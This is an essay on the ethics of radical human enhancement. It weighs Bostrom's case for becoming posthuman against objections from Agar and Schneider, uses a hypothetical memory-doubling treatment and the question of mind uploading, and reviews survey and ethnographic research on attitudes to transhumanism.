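*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) is the best-known defence of becoming posthuman. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether this is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine being enhanced gradually. A minor knee complaint clears up, difficult books start to make sense, and they get more from music and feel warmer towards the people they love. They watch less television and join a jazz band. These changes are within the human range, and few readers will object. By their 170th birthday, they are inventing new art forms and speaking a language that has grown out of English and can express thoughts no human could have.

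The second stage needs more support than the first. Bostrom points out that people with a gift, for music for example, usually seem at least as eager to develop it further as people without one. This suggests that extra ability keeps its value near the top of the human range, and it would be odd if that value ran out exactly where the range happens to end. He concedes in a footnote that some gifted people may have become gifted because they wanted it more. The argument is also compatible with Agar's position, which requires only that the value of an ability peak somewhere not very far beyond the human limit.

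Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman to growing up, as his title suggests. An adult has vastly greater powers than she had as an infant, cares about different things and remembers almost nothing of that time, yet nobody thinks it was bad for her to grow up. He writes that if people normally matured into posthumans, they would regard a failure to do so as a misfortune. Agar answers that children generally want to grow up, which gives their future adult selves some authority over choices made in childhood. An adult who has no plan to become posthuman need not defer to a posthuman who would find her marriage worthless. The appeal to what is normal is also weak because a change can be normal for a species without being desirable, as when a sea squirt digests its brain.

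Blackford finds a more practical difference between becoming posthuman and other choices people often make that will change their values, such as having a child or joining the army. People can observe parents and soldiers before making those choices, but they can't observe posthumans because nobody has become one yet.

### A memory that keeps doubling

Suppose Elena, a forty-year-old language teacher, can have a treatment every year that doubles how much she can remember. She controls what comes to mind, so painful memories do not torment her. After the first treatment, she learns her pupils' names in a day. After the fifth, she can remember 32 times as much as before, including most of the books she has read and most of her conversations with her husband, Tomas. After the tenth, she can remember about a thousand times as much and can recall any afternoon of their marriage in full detail,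 and after the twentieth, she can remember about a million times as much.

The first few treatments are clearly good for her, because they serve aims she already has and she loses nothing she values. But she and Tomas used to reconstruct an old holiday together, each supplying what the other had forgotten. By the tenth treatment, she knows exactly what they said, so he can only be right or wrong about it. She may keep quiet out of kindness when he is wrong, but then she is humouring him.

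Bostrom lists seven conditions under which someone would be most likely to remain the same person. Elena easily meets several of them, since she gains an ability without losing others, the change is slow, she chooses each step freely, and she keeps her old memories. It is less certain that she keeps her relationships and many of her basic desires, or that the change fits the story of her life. On balance, Elena is very probably still the same person with a thousandfold memory.

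Agar fears that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives so dull that they would forget them. Bostrom, replying to a similar argument, proposes better memory as a remedy. But people can remember something without caring about it. An enhanced woman might recall every minute of her wedding and care no more about it than about a school play.

A woman could welcome each treatment even if the whole series would have horrified her at the start. If each doubling left her with 95 per cent of her attachment to the things she originally cared about, twenty doublings would leave her with about 36 per cent. She might barely notice any single loss, and by the end she would be judging by standards that the treatments had helped to form.

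Agar makes this point with dementia, which people have reason to resist even when it comes on gradually. A change is therefore not good just because it is slow. But each stage of dementia is a loss by the standards of the person about to suffer it, while each of Elena's treatments looks to her like a gain. She is more like a man who accepts one promotion after another, each for good reasons, and finds at sixty that he hardly knows his children. His mistake was never considering the promotions together. Elena can avoid it if she can see roughly where the treatments lead and is free to stop.

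Elena would probably stop early if she kept only her present aims, because nothing a language teacher does needs a memory a million times larger. Bostrom could answer that she would develop new aims as her memory grew. With a memory a thousand times larger, she might want to trace the history of every word in every Romance language, and that project would give her a reason for the next doubling. This is plausible, since people's ambitions do grow with their abilities. But the reason would belong to the later Elena, and Elena at forty could share it only if she already wanted to become someone with such ambitions.

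Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes spreading the steps over generations. Nobody would get more than a moderate improvement on their own starting point, and children would receive some of the earlier improvements before birth or in infancy, when they have hardly any values or memories to lose. If only radical enhancement were available, society would generally have to do without it. Elena could double her memory once or twice, and her great-grandchildren might begin life with the thousandfold memory. This avoids most of Agar's objections about the individual, but it gives up what Kurzweil promises to people now alive, and Brennan admits that most transhumanists would be disappointed. It also moves the decision from Elena to parents, whose children cannot be consulted.

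### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that merging with AI would benefit a person, because the person might not survive the merger. She is not hostile to enhancement, and in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan's interview with her for Scientific American, she describes how the transhumanist vision enthralled her as a student. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. As the Library of Congress (2025) describes it, customers can buy "Human Calculator" for mathematics, "Zen Garden" for meditation, or "Hive Mind" for experiencing the thoughts of people they love. Schneider asks how many of these enhancements a customer could buy before ceasing to exist.

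She mainly argues against "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information, much as a program is. In an article for Nautilus, which also published *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she says that transhumanists are right to link this view to the idea that the mind is software. According to patternism, Elena survives wherever her pattern does, whether in neurons or in silicon.

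The Philosophers' Magazine review of *Artificial You* sets out Schneider's objection to patternism, the view that having a person's brain pattern is enough to be that person. Suppose a dying man's body is duplicated and his brain's pattern is copied into the duplicate. Patternism implies that the duplicate is him. But he is still lying in bed while the duplicate can walk out of the hospital, and one man cannot be two men, so having the pattern is not enough. A patternist can add that the pattern must follow one continuous path through space and time, which the duplicate's does not. Schneider thinks this version is more realistic, but it gives no principled line between uploading, which a person would not survive, and small gradual enhancements, which a person presumably would.

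Patternism has a further difficulty with enhancement. If a person is her present pattern, then doubling her memory changes the pattern and so replaces her. Patternists must therefore say how much a pattern can change before the person ceases to exist, and transhumanists need that limit to be high enough to allow radical enhancement.

The usual reply to Schneider appeals to gradual replacement. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) distinguishes this from the other way of leaving the biological brain, which is to scan it and load the result into a computer. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of someone's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any one month's replacement would kill the person. If none does, the same person exists after a hundred months, with no neurons left. At every stage, only one candidate for being the original person exists,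 so the objection about duplicates does not arise in its usual form.

The argument is strong, but a chain of small steps can mislead here, as it can with Elena's values. Someone might also collect the discarded neurons and reassemble them into a second candidate. And if Searle is right, the patient's consciousness could shrink month by month without the patient noticing, because the circuits would keep producing the right words. Agar compares this to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names. Someone with Alzheimer's would probably know about the assistant, though, while the patient might not know how much the circuits were doing.

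Gradual replacement also answers only half of the worry about a merger, because in Chalmers's case the material changes while the mind works exactly as before. Kurzweil's merger would change the mind too, as happens in Elena's case, where the brain might remain alive throughout. He therefore needs one argument that people can survive a change of material and another that they can survive a very large change of mind.

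Each position depends on a view about what makes someone the same person over time.

| Claim | What it needs personal identity to consist in |
|---|---|
| A person survives scanning and copying | The pattern alone |
| A person survives gradual replacement | A continuous mind, whatever carries it |
| A person ends when the brain is gone | The living brain or body |
| A person ends when the mind changes too much | Close links of memory, character and plans |
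| A person can grow into a posthuman | Overlapping links, as between child and adult |

Agar's wager does not need any of these views to be true, because it is an argument from uncertainty. Schneider's objection strengthens the wager. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the upload is unconscious and, if it is conscious, a 30 per cent chance that it is someone else. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, and a successful upload would have to be about 1.8 times as good as refusing to be worth the risk.

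Bostrom uses the example of growing up to challenge the strict view that large mental changes end a person. The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because the links of memory and intention would not last that long. Bostrom replies that the links between a small child and an adult are also weak. If the child survives growing up, a person might also survive becoming posthuman. If the child does not survive, people already accept the loss of identity in that strict sense and do not regard it as a disaster.

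This is a good reply to Glannon and to anyone who thinks that weaker links are bad in themselves. It does not answer the claim that a person is a living brain, because a child's brain stays alive as she grows up. Transhumanists could avoid that dispute by following Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is the continuity of a mind, not strict identity. A dying man could then value his duplicate's future almost as much as his own, although many people would find that hard to believe when they had to choose.

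### What the public says it wants

Most Americans do not want the enhancements that pollsters have described to them. In 2016, the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 adults about a brain implant that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. About 69 per cent said the idea worried them, and 32 per cent would want the implant for themselves. In a 2022 Pew report, based on a survey of 10,260 adults, 20 per cent wanted a chip that would let them process information far more quickly and accurately, and 78 per cent did not. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad. The two surveys described somewhat different devices, so the drop from 32 to 20 per cent may not reflect a change in opinion.

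Support depends heavily on what the technology is for. In the 2022 report, 77 per cent of those surveyed favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured using them against mental decline in old age. About half would want gene editing that greatly reduced their own baby's risk of serious disease.

Many people also make something like Agar's distinction. In 2016 Pew asked about synthetic blood that would improve speed, strength and stamina. 47 per cent called it an appropriate use of technology if it brought people to their own peak, but only 28 per cent did if it took them far above any known human. Agar still needs arguments for his distinction, because the same answers could come from the kind of status quo bias that the reversal test was designed to detect.

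Whether people say they want longer lives depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2013 Pew asked 2,012 adults about treatments that would let the average person live to at least 120, and 56 per cent said they would not want them. When Donner and colleagues (2016) told about a thousand Americans that they would also stay physically and mentally healthy, a large majority wanted to reach 120 or more. Bostrom cites an older survey in which 27 per cent wanted to live to 100, given what they expected old age to be like. Later in that survey, 64 per cent said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suspects that people give socially approved answers until the question sounds like a practical choice. A simpler explanation is that the first question made them think of frailty and the second of health.

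Opinion outside the United States is mixed. The security company Kaspersky commissioned a survey of 14,500 adults in 16 countries in 2020, and 63 per cent said they would consider using technology to augment their bodies. Being willing to consider augmentation is much weaker than wanting it, and the question covered far milder changes than a brain implant.

These surveys show how many people share an ideal when it is described in a certain way. They are poor evidence of whether the ideal is right, partly because people are bad at judging unfamiliar lives. Many able-bodied people say life would not be worth living if they were paralysed, but Bostrom reports that most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. People who turn down an implant in a survey may be making a similar mistake, as may enthusiasts who are sure they would love being posthuman.

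Whether people want radical enhancement does not settle whether it would be good for them. Even if nine in ten people wanted a thousandfold increase in memory, they could all be wrong about how it would affect their marriages. Bostrom's arguments would also be no weaker if nobody wanted it. He says that wanting something does not make it desirable, even when the people best placed to judge agree in wanting it. Surveys do matter to a government deciding what to permit or fund, since citizens have a claim to be heard whether or not they are right.

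### Who approves of mind uploading

Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, and colleagues studied which traits go with approval of mind uploading. In four studies published in 2018, a total of 952 participants read a short story about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, and judged his action. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who cared a great deal about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned the transfer more.

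Participants who feared death or condemned suicide were more accepting of the transfer, presumably because they saw it as a way of staying alive. If the scientist died and left a copy behind, as Schneider would suspect, they approved of something much closer to what they usually condemn. Their moral judgement depended on the story's assumption that the scientist would still be the same person after the transfer.

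In a later study of about a thousand people (2021), Laakasuo and colleagues found more approval of mind uploading among those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Critics should not make too much of this, because a view can be correct even if selfish or squeamish people are more likely to hold it. The studies help to explain why arguments about uploading so often fail to persuade, since people bring different fears and stories to them. They would be most useful for checking whether a poll measures a considered view or a reaction to one vivid detail.

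### What transhumanists want

Transhumanists are unrepresentative of the public. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2005 and 2007, and most respondents were secular men. More of them identified as left-wing than as libertarian. The surveys are old, and they missed sympathisers who did not join or reply. Farman likewise describes the movement as overwhelmingly white, mostly Anglo-American and disproportionately male, but finds that free-market individualism dominates in Silicon Valley. Both accounts can be accurate, because the surveys counted all respondents equally, while a few billionaires decide which projects receive the most money.

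Anthropologists who spend time with transhumanists can find out what they mean by words that questionnaires leave undefined. Farman studied Americans who arrange to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival. A frozen member is legally dead, but the people who look after the body regard him as a person in suspension, to whom they still have duties. Someone who ticks a box marked "immortality" may have in mind this kind of waiting, a copy in a computer, or a body that does not age.

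The ideal also varies from place to place. Anya Bernstein, who worked with Russian transhumanists, found that they disagreed about how the mind depends on the body. Many hoped more for a future shared with their relatives than for individual escape, and Bernstein connects this to Russian cosmism, an older movement to overcome death through science. Jon Bialecki studied Mormon transhumanists in the United States, who see technology as a possible means to ends their church already teaches, such as the resurrection of the dead and human beings becoming gods.

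This fieldwork suggests that not all transhumanists share Kurzweil's ideal. A woman who wants her grandparents back is not asking for faster thought, and more computing power would satisfy her only if it helped to revive them. The fieldwork also weakens the claim that the movement merely expresses Californian individualism. But fieldworkers choose small groups because those groups are interesting, so their studies cannot show how common each ideal is.

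None of these people has yet lived with a radical enhancement. When people begin to take them, researchers could interview them before each step, record what they would count as a loss, and interview them and their families afterwards. If Elena said at forty that she would never want to find Tomas dull, and at fifty she found him dull, researchers would have a record of a standard she might no longer apply. This would not settle whether she judged better at forty or at fifty, but the next person considering the treatment would know what had happened to someone who took it.
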